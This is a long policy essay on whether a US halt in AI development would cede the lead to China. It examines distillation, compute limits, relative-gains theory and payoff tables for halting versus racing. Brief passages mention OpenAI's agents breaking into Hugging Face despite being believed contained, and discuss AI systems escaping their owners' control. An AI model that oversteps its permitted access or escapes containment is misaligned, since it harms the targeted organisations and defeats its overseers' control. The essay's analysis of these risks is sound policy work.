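Some researchers think that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, has only a small effect on Chinese AI progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it substantially. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines how Chinese labs used Claude in the cases Anthropic described and finds the impact very mixed.

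The newsletter Interconnected argues that startups distil because they lack data, and that China's big technology companies have much less need to. As evidence, it notes that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the biggest, of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. A company that could easily do without Claude would have had little reason to do this.

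Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a partial test. Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspected distillers. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and they may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. In November, an American rule restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Zhipu's next flagship model, due that month, fell behind schedule. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

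The two measures came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Kyle Chan, the Brookings analyst, told Lin that losing distillation mainly hurts the updates between flagship models, while losing rented chips hurts the large training runs that produce the flagships. If he is right, Chinese labs depend on American hardware at least as much as on American models. A halt would stop the supply of new models to copy but would not take away the chips. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027.

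A halt would also leave the latest American models available to copy, unless the companies withdrew them. Hiding a model's reasoning gives limited protection against copying in programming. ChinaTalk explains that a developer using Claude to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Chinese labs can train on that record and check the code themselves. Programming is also the area where China appears to have gained most from following American models and is closest to the United States.

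This matters because AI research is mostly software work. A Chinese lab with a good enough programming model could use it to build a better one, and would then need less from the American labs. It is unclear how soon this could happen. Fist and colleagues find that AI does a growing share of AI research but see limited evidence that this has sped up progress. Anthropic's tests suggest a faster trend since Mythos, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August. Automated researchers may need chips for their experiments, and a shortage would hold back China more than the United States.

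Theft could end the lead much faster. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. If American labs keep working, a thief gains several months and then starts to fall behind again. During a halt, the stolen model would remain the best available, so a single theft would bring China level with the United States until the halt ended.

### A cap on computing power

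ChinaTalk draws on work by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought on how the United States might slow AI development. One of its two scenarios limits either the computing power labs use for research or the research work they hand over to AI. ChinaTalk expects these limits to use up a good part of the American lead, but not all of it.

By IFP's figures, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a lab that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its lead. The table uses the figure of 3.25 months per doubling from above and assumes that distillation always recovers half of the lead the chips produce.

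| Computing power American labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead from chips alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| An eighth | 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

A cut by half would therefore shorten the actual lead by a little over one and a half months. American progress would stall for about three months while the labs made up for the missing chips, and then continue at its old speed. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because labs also use computing power to discover better methods. With fewer experiments, they would find fewer better methods, and the loss would grow over time.

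The table also assumes that American labs keep adding chips as fast as Chinese labs after the cut. Under a fixed ceiling they couldn't, so the lead would shrink by about another 1.6 months each time Chinese labs doubled their computing power. After a cut by half, three doublings would eliminate the remaining lead, which would take three years if the doublings came once a year.

The effect of limiting automated research depends on where the government sets the limit. Fist and colleagues propose that once such work passes a risk threshold, labs should move people and chips from the dangerous part to safety research or to deploying existing AI. They think progress could still be much faster than today. Such a limit might not shrink the United States' present lead. If the limit instead held American labs to today's speed while Chinese labs automated freely and progressed 50% faster, a seven-month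 lead would last 14 months.

### A six-month release delay

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs keep building models but hold each one back for an extra six months of safety testing. This does not slow research, so if Chinese labs carried on as before, the true lead would stay at nine months. But the newest American models on sale would be six months older, and Chinese models would trail those by only one month.

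But Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer for American models to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that they gain a bit more than 6.5 months of progress in total by following, so a six-month delay could erase most of that gain. If they lost a full six months, they would trail the released American models by seven months, as they do now, and the unreleased ones by 15.

The likely result is between these extremes, since Chinese labs could keep learning from older models and do more of their own reinforcement learning. In either case, the true lead is at least as long as before. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese competitors. Labs would also hold more unreleased models that spies could steal.

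### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks is a small, real example of slowing down while rivals continue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. With this delay, the company risks falling six weeks further behind OpenAI and Google, or somewhat less if the smaller experiments it continued improve the eventual model.

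When one American lab waits, the United States loses almost none of its lead over China as long as another American lab is about as good, since a country's lead depends on its best lab. If every American lab had waited six weeks while China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would have shrunk by about a fifth.

### A halt longer than the lead

Under a full halt, by contrast, the American frontier stops moving. If Chinese labs kept their present speed, they would pass the best released American models after about seven months and the unreleased ones after about nine. They would need longer if they no longer gained anything from following American labs. They would then have to reach the American level with their own chips, which put them 13 months behind on IFP's figures. It could take longer still if they also depend on new American research to improve their methods.

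On these estimates, a three-month halt would leave the United States clearly ahead. After six months it would probably still lead, though perhaps only because of models it had not released. After a year either country could be ahead, and after two years China almost certainly would be. The second premise is therefore true only for a long halt, unless Chinese progress stalls. A successful theft would make it true much sooner.

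China might not stay ahead for long after American labs resumed work. Those labs would still have far more computing power if they had kept buying chips during the halt. As followers, they could also learn from Chinese models, unless Chinese labs stopped publishing them. But if Chinese labs had automated much of their research in the meantime, they might be advancing too fast for American labs to catch up.

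## Why states count relative gains, and whether an AI lead turns into power

A long enough American halt would probably put China in the lead. How much the United States would lose depends on what China could do with the better models. A seven-month lead in smartphones brings a country some extra sales, but the same lead in a weapon nobody can resist could let it dictate terms to everyone else. The third premise of the relative-gains argument is that a lead in AI would be much like a lead in such a weapon. Political scientists have long disagreed about when a state should mind that its rival gains more than it does, and their work helps to test that premise.

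### Why insecure states compare gains

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to the lack of any authority above the competing groups. Groups can start competing for power even if none of them is greedy, and no amount of power is quite enough to end the competition.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when insecure states consider cooperating, they ask who will gain more. Even if a deal makes both states richer, the one with the larger share could spend the difference on harming the other, and there is no court or police force to stop it.

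A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis reproduces in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, shows officials thinking this way. Britain was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and Russia might build one as well. The officials compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. They conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. They still favoured building, because they thought being the only side without a railway would be much worse. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. People who say that China will jump ahead if America slows down make the same comparison, and they also leave out the possibility that both countries slow down.

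A state has more reason to fear being left behind if its rival could then do it serious harm. Jervis thought that the harm a state risks by showing restraint when its rival does not drives the security dilemma more than anything else. When a friend worried that war would ruin England, Adam Smith replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation", meaning that a nation can survive a lot of damage. States that can survive a setback don't need to react to every ambiguous sign of danger, because they can wait to see what the rival does before responding.

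Both sides of the dispute over the hydrogen bomb around 1950 expected the Soviet Union to keep working on the weapon, but they disagreed about what a Soviet lead would do to the United States. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was so large that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters believed that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first. Much of the disagreement about AI is also about what a rival's lead would do.

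### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco turned Waltz's reasoning into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), an article written against scholars who were more hopeful about international institutions. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care above all about preventing others from improving their relative position. The value *U* that a state places on an arrangement is then

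*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is the weight it gives to the gap between them.

Suppose a deal gives the home state 6 and the rival 8, while refusing it leaves each with 5.5. A government that ignored its rival's gains would accept. With *k* = 0.5, the deal is worth 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, so the government refuses. With *k* = 0.1, it is worth 5.8, so the government accepts. The decision changes at *k* = 0.25, where both options are worth 5.5.

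Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies, but that it varied a good deal. It is higher when the other state is a long-standing adversary, when the matter concerns security, and when the state's own power has been declining. It also rises when a state can easily turn its gains into capabilities, and when those capabilities are useful in other areas. An American official could say that nearly all of these conditions hold for AI and China. But the third premise is supposed to establish the last two, so an official who picks a high *k* because AI gives its holder power has already assumed that premise.

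The formula also leaves out what happens if the state refuses, which is Lieshout's main objection in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992). His example is a state that dislikes how much its ally would gain from an alliance, but joins anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Counting the result of a refusal can also reverse the outcome in the example above. If the rival could get 7.5 elsewhere after a refusal, refusing would be worth 5.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5 to the home state. The deal is worth 5, so even a government with *k* = 0.5 should take it, because the rival is ahead by 2 either way and the home state gets more with the deal.

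Officials considering a halt therefore have to compare the damage from a Chinese lead with what would happen without the halt, including the chance that both countries lose control of their AI systems. Uncontrolled AI could be the common enemy that Lieshout describes.

Lieshout also found that Grieco's formula is more lenient than his written claim. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to cooperate, or sharply limit its commitment, if it believes its partners are gaining more. Yet if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. Because the result is positive, the state should accept the deal, even though its partner gains more than twice as much. A government can therefore care a great deal about relative gains and still let China close some of the gap in return for a large enough improvement in safety.

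### When a gap becomes dangerous

Grieco's *k* describes how much a state cares about a gap but doesn't explain why. Powell (1991) offered an explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. In his model, states have fixed preferences. They want only to do well for themselves, and any concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face. If the losses from fighting are small enough, a state that gains more today can use its advantage to attack tomorrow, so its neighbour has to care about the gap. If the losses are too large for fighting to be worthwhile, no state can use the gap against another, and cooperation becomes possible.

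A simple calculation in the spirit of Powell's model shows how this works. Two states each hold half of something worth 100, and either can attack the other. The winner takes everything, the loser gets nothing, and the attacker loses 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. With even odds, an attack brings 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 on average, which is less than the 50 the attacker already has. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 70 percent, so a deal that raises the rival's chance from 50 to 60 percent gives it no reason to attack. If the attacker loses only 5 by fighting, the threshold falls to 55 percent, and the same deal makes an attack worthwhile for the rival. If the attacker loses more than 50, no attack is worthwhile, even one that is certain to succeed.

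The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an all-out war between them would do each far more harm than victory could make up for. A better AI model would change this for China only if it reduced the harm China would suffer by attacking, for instance by making American retaliation impossible. Merely improving China's odds of winning wouldn't be enough. Hacking a power company, or threatening to, exposes the attacker to much less harm, so a modest AI advantage could be enough to make that kind of pressure worthwhile.

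*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, argues that the two camps were debating assumptions when they should have asked what makes states care about gaps. It also disputes a popular reason for optimism, that states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating next time. In the essay's example, two players who cooperate for three rounds lose 3 each, while two who exploit each other lose 15 each. But this reasoning fails if one side can eliminate the other, because the players are then in a different game, with no next round in which the loser can retaliate.

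Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the number of states also matters. Suppose the home state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other states. With only two states, it refuses the deal that gives it 6 and its rival 8, because it falls behind by 2. If there is a third state that gains nothing, the others' average is 4, and the home state comes out 2 ahead. With ten states, eight of which gain nothing, the others' average is about 0.9, and the home state comes out about 5.1 ahead. Both cooperating states gain relative to those that stay out, so the fear of relative losses weakens quickly as the number of states grows.

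AI is a hard case for cooperation because only two countries have labs near the frontier, and each is the other's main rival. Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to gaps in gains when their capabilities differ greatly, but this hardly applies to the world's two largest economies. A lead is also relative by definition, since two countries can't both be ahead. But both countries can share much of what AI produces. If an American model helps to find a cancer drug, Chinese patients can take the drug too. How much Washington should worry about relative gains therefore depends on how much of AI's value comes from being first.

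### Attack, defence and general-purpose models

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. These two conditions produce four possible worlds. The table lists them, along with what each would look like for AI and hacking.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
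|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive work look alike** | Doubly dangerous. General models find flaws in software faster than its owners can fix them. | The dilemma remains, but both states can be fairly safe. The same models exist, and owners fix most flaws in time. |
| **Offensive and defensive work look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States can build tools that only defend, but attacking is cheaper. | Doubly stable. Tools that only defend are enough to keep attackers out. |

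Whether attack or defence has the advantage involves two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait.

In hacking, a model that can find flaws is useful to both sides. Defenders have the source code and can use the model to find and fix flaws before they release a program. But an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, and a hospital or water company may take months to install a fix. Attackers therefore probably have the advantage for a while after each big improvement in models, and defenders may recover it later. This makes a lead of several months more valuable than it sounds, because many organisations take about that long to protect themselves. A country that is ahead can also use those months to repair its own systems.

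A secret flaw becomes worthless once somebody fixes it, so a state that has collected many has a reason to use them early in a crisis.

Telling defensive from offensive AI work is even harder. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the model inside is learning to treat disease or break into networks, and a general-purpose model may learn both in the same training run. China's minister of state security described Anthropic's Mythos as a potential threat to critical infrastructure, although American companies could use its skills to protect their own infrastructure.

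Jervis thought that when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, all states get some warning of aggression, and governments can agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. With AI, all three benefits are in doubt. Jervis also recalled that interwar diplomats argued endlessly over which weapons were offensive, and he quoted a British foreign secretary who replied that a blurred line still has clear ground on either side. There are some clear cases with AI too, such as a lab using its model to find a flaw in a foreign company's software and reporting it to the company, which plainly helps defence. But this shows only how the lab is using the model at the time, and the same model could later be used for attack.

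So AI belongs in the upper row of the table, and it may move between the two columns as models and defences improve. Neither government can make itself much safer through better AI without worrying the other. Each would therefore fear the other's lead, but that fear may or may not be justified. Before 1914, European leaders believed that attack had a large advantage, so they built up their armies and rushed to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then proved them wrong.

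### How a lead of months could become decisive

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea that the first project to build a vastly more capable AI could gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to impose its will on everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead of a few decades that the American-led coalition had when it defeated Iraq in 1991.

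The argument depends on AI doing AI research. At present, a lab that is six months ahead stays roughly the same distance ahead in capability. If its models can do most of the research, each improvement makes them better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. The capability gap can then grow enormously even if the lead stays at six months.

Suppose a lab takes six months to double its software's efficiency, and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's. When it completes its fifth, after about 20 months, its software is more than four times as efficient. By its eighth, after 25 months, its software is more than eleven times as efficient, although the rival is still only six months behind.

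Whether progress would speed up like this depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each doubling requires more than twice as much research effort as the one before, better AI researchers may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Experiments also need chips, so even a thousand very capable automated researchers that share one cluster would have to wait for their results. Fist and colleagues saw limited evidence of such acceleration so far.

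Even a huge lead in software would have to be turned into power. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent systems to do decades of military research in years, and to produce swarms of tiny drones, much better missile defences, and sensors that could find even quiet submarines. These technologies matter because they would threaten nuclear deterrence, which otherwise makes war between the two countries too destructive to contemplate.

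Jervis explains why such defences would alarm a rival. Nuclear peace rests on each side's ability to destroy the other's cities after absorbing an attack. A state that could protect its cities would escape this threat and could start making demands. Under deterrence, a missile shield is therefore an offensive weapon, and so is equipment for hunting the submarines that carry the other side's missiles. An AI that could reliably find those submarines would change the balance more than one that designed a better tank.

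But submarines and shields take years to develop and build. The leader would have to test its designs, set up factories and deploy the results while the rival watched and responded. Jervis thought a state could protect its retaliatory forces for much less than a rival would have to spend to threaten them. A few surviving missiles would make an attack ruinous for the attacker. He was writing about 1970s technology, and AI might change those costs. But a leader would still need great confidence in an untested system before risking its cities on it.

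A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but only if research accelerates despite limited chips, the results work outside a computer, and the leader finishes before its rival can copy or steal the results or retaliate. A lead of six or seven months would be enough only if most of this happened very quickly. Proponents are right, however, that if it did, nobody would have much time to correct a mistake.

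### Diffusion and adoption

Most technologies have given countries power more slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studied how industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the leading economies. He concluded that a country's rise depended most on how widely it spread general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, and much less on who invented them or dominated the newest sector. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding's explanation is that the United States succeeded in spreading machine tools, and the skills to use them, across many industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because the United States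 was better at putting computers to use throughout its economy.

If AI follows this pattern, officials can learn little from the number of months between the best American and Chinese models. Training engineers, connecting hospitals and rebuilding factories would matter more. A halt would not stop most of that work, because companies could keep using the models they already have. China's "AI Plus" plan would be a more serious challenge than a Chinese lab topping a ranking. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

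Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. To gain more, they had to rearrange the whole factory around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades as well, especially where the danger of mistakes gives managers good reason to be careful. If adoption takes 20 years, a seven-month lead is about 3 percent of that time.

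This argument is strong for economic power but weaker where a small organisation can use a new model without changing much else. An intelligence agency that obtains a better hacking model doesn't have to wait for factories to reorganise. The essay also appeared before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that didn't require years of adapting institutions.

Armies fall somewhere in between. They have to train soldiers, buy equipment and rewrite plans, and they can still use the right technology badly. Germany broke through the Ardennes with tanks in 1940. France had tanks too, and Jervis cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's judgement that a properly concentrated armoured reserve could have turned the breakthrough into a disaster for Germany. An army a few months behind in AI could beat one that is ahead if it has learned to use its models better.

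### Which lead counts

Critics of the race, such as Bauschard, ask what a country would be leading in. A country can have the best model but trail in how much people use its models, as the United States did on OpenRouter in September 2026. It can also lead in chips but trail in factories.

The same lead can be worth more to one country than to another, because its value depends on what the holder can combine it with. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain. A superior British fleet would bring Britain no closer to Berlin, because Britain had no comparable army to send. Jervis calls this half correct, since the British navy could still seize German colonies and stop German trade.

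A Chinese AI lead may be more dangerous than an American one of the same length, because China has the larger manufacturing base and could turn a better drone design into large numbers of drones sooner. The United States has more computing power, which would help it more in work done entirely on computers, such as hacking or further AI research. Models alone don't win wars, as critics say, but China already has many of the other things a war requires.

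A lead can also bring power because people believe it matters. Jervis observed that once both sides had enough nuclear missiles to destroy each other, extra missiles had little military use. But if either government thought superiority mattered, it would matter in a crisis, because the side that felt stronger would stand firm and the other might back down. He thought the effect was greatest when both sides held this belief, and that other countries took their view of the nuclear balance largely from American debates. When American officials say that every month of AI lead counts, they may be giving a future Chinese lead bargaining value that the models alone would not give it.

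A lead of a few months probably brings some power in hacking and intelligence, less on the battlefield and very little through the wider economy. It matters much more if AI starts to speed up AI research. Officials who defend the third premise therefore have to specify which of these effects they mean. Most of the public case for racing relies on the possibility of self-accelerating research, because falling behind in the other areas rarely seems bad enough to justify risking a catastrophe.

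### Power from a system that nobody controls

The more capable an AI must be to give its owner a decisive advantage, the more dangerous it is likely to be if it doesn't do what its owner wants. If China built such a system first and lost control of it, the Chinese government would gain nothing, because it couldn't use the system to impose its will on a rival. The United States would then face an uncontrolled AI, the danger the halt was meant to avoid, rather than a Chinese victory.

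An official who fears a decisive Chinese advantage has to believe that Chinese labs could keep a very powerful system under control, because otherwise their lead would not turn into Chinese power. If they could, American labs could perhaps do it too, which weakens the case for a halt. It is reasonable to fear both a Chinese advantage and a loss of control, but the two would mostly happen in different futures, so adding them together at full strength counts some of the danger twice.

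The usual reply is that a rival could stop just short of the point where it would lose control and use the best system it could still manage. Thousands of copies of an obedient model that writes excellent attack software might do serious damage without being superintelligent. A state could also get useful work from a model it didn't fully trust, if people checked the results and kept the model away from open networks.

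This reply is much stronger against an early halt than a late one. Suppose that systems become uncontrollable at some level of capability. If the United States halts well below that level, China can gain a lot of usable power by continuing up to it. China has little left to gain if the halt comes just below that level, because it would lose control of its systems at the next step. It could still gain from a late halt if its researchers found better ways to control AI, since that would raise the level at which China loses control.

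In practice, neither government knows where that level is. OpenAI believed it had contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A state that tried to stop just short of losing control would have to recognise that point in advance, under pressure from a rival it believed was close behind. It might stop too early and gain little, or learn that it had gone too far only after its system escaped.

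## When halting alone beats continuing: the payoffs worked through

The fourth premise is that losing the lead would be worse than the misalignment risk a halt removes. Nobody has measured the probabilities, and people disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Arithmetic therefore can't settle whether the premise is true, but it can show which of those disagreements affect the answer. The probabilities and values below are illustrative unless they come from a named model.

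Suppose a government must decide whether to let its labs build a system that would give its owner a large advantage but cause a catastrophe if it escaped control. Count a safe success at home as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, whichever country causes it. Two other outcomes fall between these values. The rival building the system safely is worth *w* to the home state, and nobody building it is worth *s*. An American official who sets *w* at 0.3 thinks a secure Chinese lead is as bad as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of American success and a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

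### One government's choice

If the home labs build the system, they cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, so continuing is worth 1 − *p*. If they halt, the rival builds it with probability *q*, and the rival's system causes a catastrophe with probability *p′*. Halting is therefore worth

*q*(1 − *p′*)*w* + (1 − *q*)*s*

and the government should halt if this is more than 1 − *p*. The first three premises are already inside the formula. *q* is high if the rival continues and gets there, and *w* is low if its lead turns into power over the state that stopped.

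Take *w* = 0.3, *p′* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8. If the rival is 90 percent likely to build after a halt, halting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.269, which is better than continuing only if *p* exceeds about 73 percent. If the rival is 30 percent likely to build, halting is worth 0.623 and is better once *p* exceeds about 38 percent. The table gives this cutoff for other values of *q* and *w*.

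| Chance the rival builds after a halt | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | never | 79% | 58% |
| 90% | 92% | 73% | 54% |
| 60% | 68% | 55% | 43% |
| 30% | 44% | 38% | 31% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The top left corner shows the relative-gains argument in its strongest form. If an official is certain that China will build, and thinks a Chinese success is no better than a catastrophe, halting is worth zero to them. Continuing at a 99 percent risk of catastrophe is still worth 0.01, so no risk short of certainty justifies a halt. But both assumptions are extreme, and the first is hard to defend for a short halt, since China would probably need many months to overtake the halted project.

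*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance (*p*) of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance (*q*) that China will build it if the United States halts. The United States regards a Chinese success as equal to a catastrophe. If catastrophe is worth 0, and a world without superintelligence and a world with a controlled American one are each worth 1, continuing is worth 0.9 and halting 0.8, so a government that cares only about its own survival builds. With these values, halting is better exactly when *p* is greater than *q*.

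Even in the most favourable row of the table, halting beats continuing only if the risk of catastrophe is above 20 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. The table's cutoffs are higher partly because it uses *s* = 0.8, which assumes a halt gives up a fifth of the value of safe AI. That might be right for a permanent halt, but a halt of a year or two would mostly delay the benefits, so *s* could be 0.98. If the rival were also only 10 percent likely to build in that time, halting would beat continuing at any risk above about 10 percent.

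A reckless rival makes halting less attractive. With *q* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.3, raising *p′* from 30 to 60 percent raises the cutoff from 73 to 81 percent, because a rival that builds after the halt is now likely to cause the same catastrophe. If the danger lies in the technology itself, both countries' labs run the same risk. If the rival is also certain to build, halting changes only who takes that risk. Halting is then worth (1 − *p*)*w*, which is less than the 1 − *p* from continuing, however high the risk is, as long as *w* is below 1.

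People who think this analysis is far too tolerant of catastrophe usually disagree about the value of *w*. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who, considering the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Anyone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than foreign domination has to put *w* close to 1 on this scale. If *w* and *s* are both 1, halting is worth 1 − *qp′*, and the government only has to compare the two courses' chances of catastrophe. With *q* = 0.9 and *p′* = 0.3, halting is better if continuing has more than a 27 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the two countries' labs are equally dangerous, halting is better unless the rival is certain to build.

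So at the same 40 percent risk, someone with Compton's values should halt, while an official with *w* = 0.3 who expects China to build should continue. More evidence about misalignment wouldn't make them agree unless it changed *p* a lot.

The formula overstates the value of continuing because it treats the danger as over once the home labs succeed. Chinese labs might still build their own system and lose control of it. If the chance of that were 20 percent, continuing would be worth 0.8(1 − *p*), and the cutoff at *q* = 0.9 would fall from 73 to 66 percent.

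### How long to wait

A government can also choose how long to halt. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, which lowers *p*, but it also gives the rival time to overtake. Suppose a rival that overtakes always builds the system first, which leaves the home state with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. The table shows what each delay is worth if *p* starts at 50 percent and safety work lowers it quickly at first and then more slowly. The chances of being overtaken in the table roughly match the earlier estimates of how long the American lead would survive a halt.

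| Delay | Risk if the home labs then build | Chance the rival has overtaken | Value to the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 months | 40% | 5% | 0.58 |
| 6 months | 33% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 25% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 2 years | 20% | 95% | 0.24 |

Waiting three months has a value of 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.58, which is higher than the value of building at once or waiting a year. The government should keep waiting as long as another month of safety work adds more value than the added danger of being overtaken takes away. Between three and six months, the two effects almost cancel out. The risk falls by seven points, which raises the value by about 0.067, while the chance of being overtaken rises by 15 points, which lowers it by about 0.069.

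Someone who accepts the relative-gains argument against a two-year halt can therefore still support a three-month one. But the result depends on the safety work succeeding. If *p* stayed at 50 percent, any delay would be worse than building at once. If *p* started at 10 percent and fell by the same proportion, to 8 percent after three months, the delay would be worth 0.88, compared with 0.90 for building at once. A short delay makes sense when the danger is substantial and researchers know how to reduce it in the time available.

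Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study the same trade-off when both states choose. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology at a rate that depends on luck. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it is capable of, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk. Both states would always rather lose than have a disaster occur, but their enmity, the model's term for how much they mind losing, varies.

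The behavior of the state that is behind matters most. If enmity is moderate, or if this laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits until it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, because waiting would probably mean losing. The leader may then take more risk too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

In their model, safety research done during a delay can also make the race more dangerous. In one numerical example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version when its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can as well. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall danger, because both states would start using a version they had been holding back.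 Larger reductions in risk would still help. An American lab that used a three-month halt to make a frightening system moderately safe, and published how, might lead Chinese labs to build one.

### When the rival is choosing too

So far we have treated the rival's choice as a probability. But China's government would also weigh the danger to itself against an American lead, and its choice may depend on what it expects Washington to do. The simplest way to show this is a game in which each country either halts or races.

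Suppose a country that builds alone runs a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, they cut corners and the risk rises to 50 percent, with each equally likely to finish first. With *w* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8 as before, the payoffs to the United States are as follows.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States halts** | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| **The United States races** | 0.6 | 0.325 |

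Racing alone is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the United States. Halting alone is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the chance that China succeeds safely multiplied by what that success is worth to the United States. If both race, the chance of a safe outcome is 50 percent, and that outcome is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.3, which gives 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. China's payoffs are symmetric.

The United States does better by halting if China halts (a payoff of 0.8 rather than 0.6) and by racing if China races (0.325 rather than 0.18). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to halt if it is confident enough that the other will halt too. How confident it needs to be depends on the same payoffs.

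The relative-gains argument usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. Whether that assumption is right depends on the risk. The next table changes only the risk of building alone and keeps everything else the same, including the extra ten points of risk when both race.

| Risk of building alone | Both halt | Race alone | Both race | Halt alone | Best choice |
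|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.27 | Race whatever the rival does (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.18 | Do what the rival does (assurance game) |
| 85% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Halt whatever the rival does |

At a 10 percent risk, each country would race even if it knew the other had stopped, and each would end up with 0.52 instead of the 0.8 it would get if both halted. The prisoner's dilemma ends at 20 percent, where racing alone is worth no more than both halting. Above about 81 percent, halting is better even if the rival races.

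Across the wide range from 20 to 81 percent, a government should halt if it can count on China to halt, and race if it is sure China will race. Two officials could therefore agree about every number in the table and still give opposite advice because they disagree about whether China will halt.

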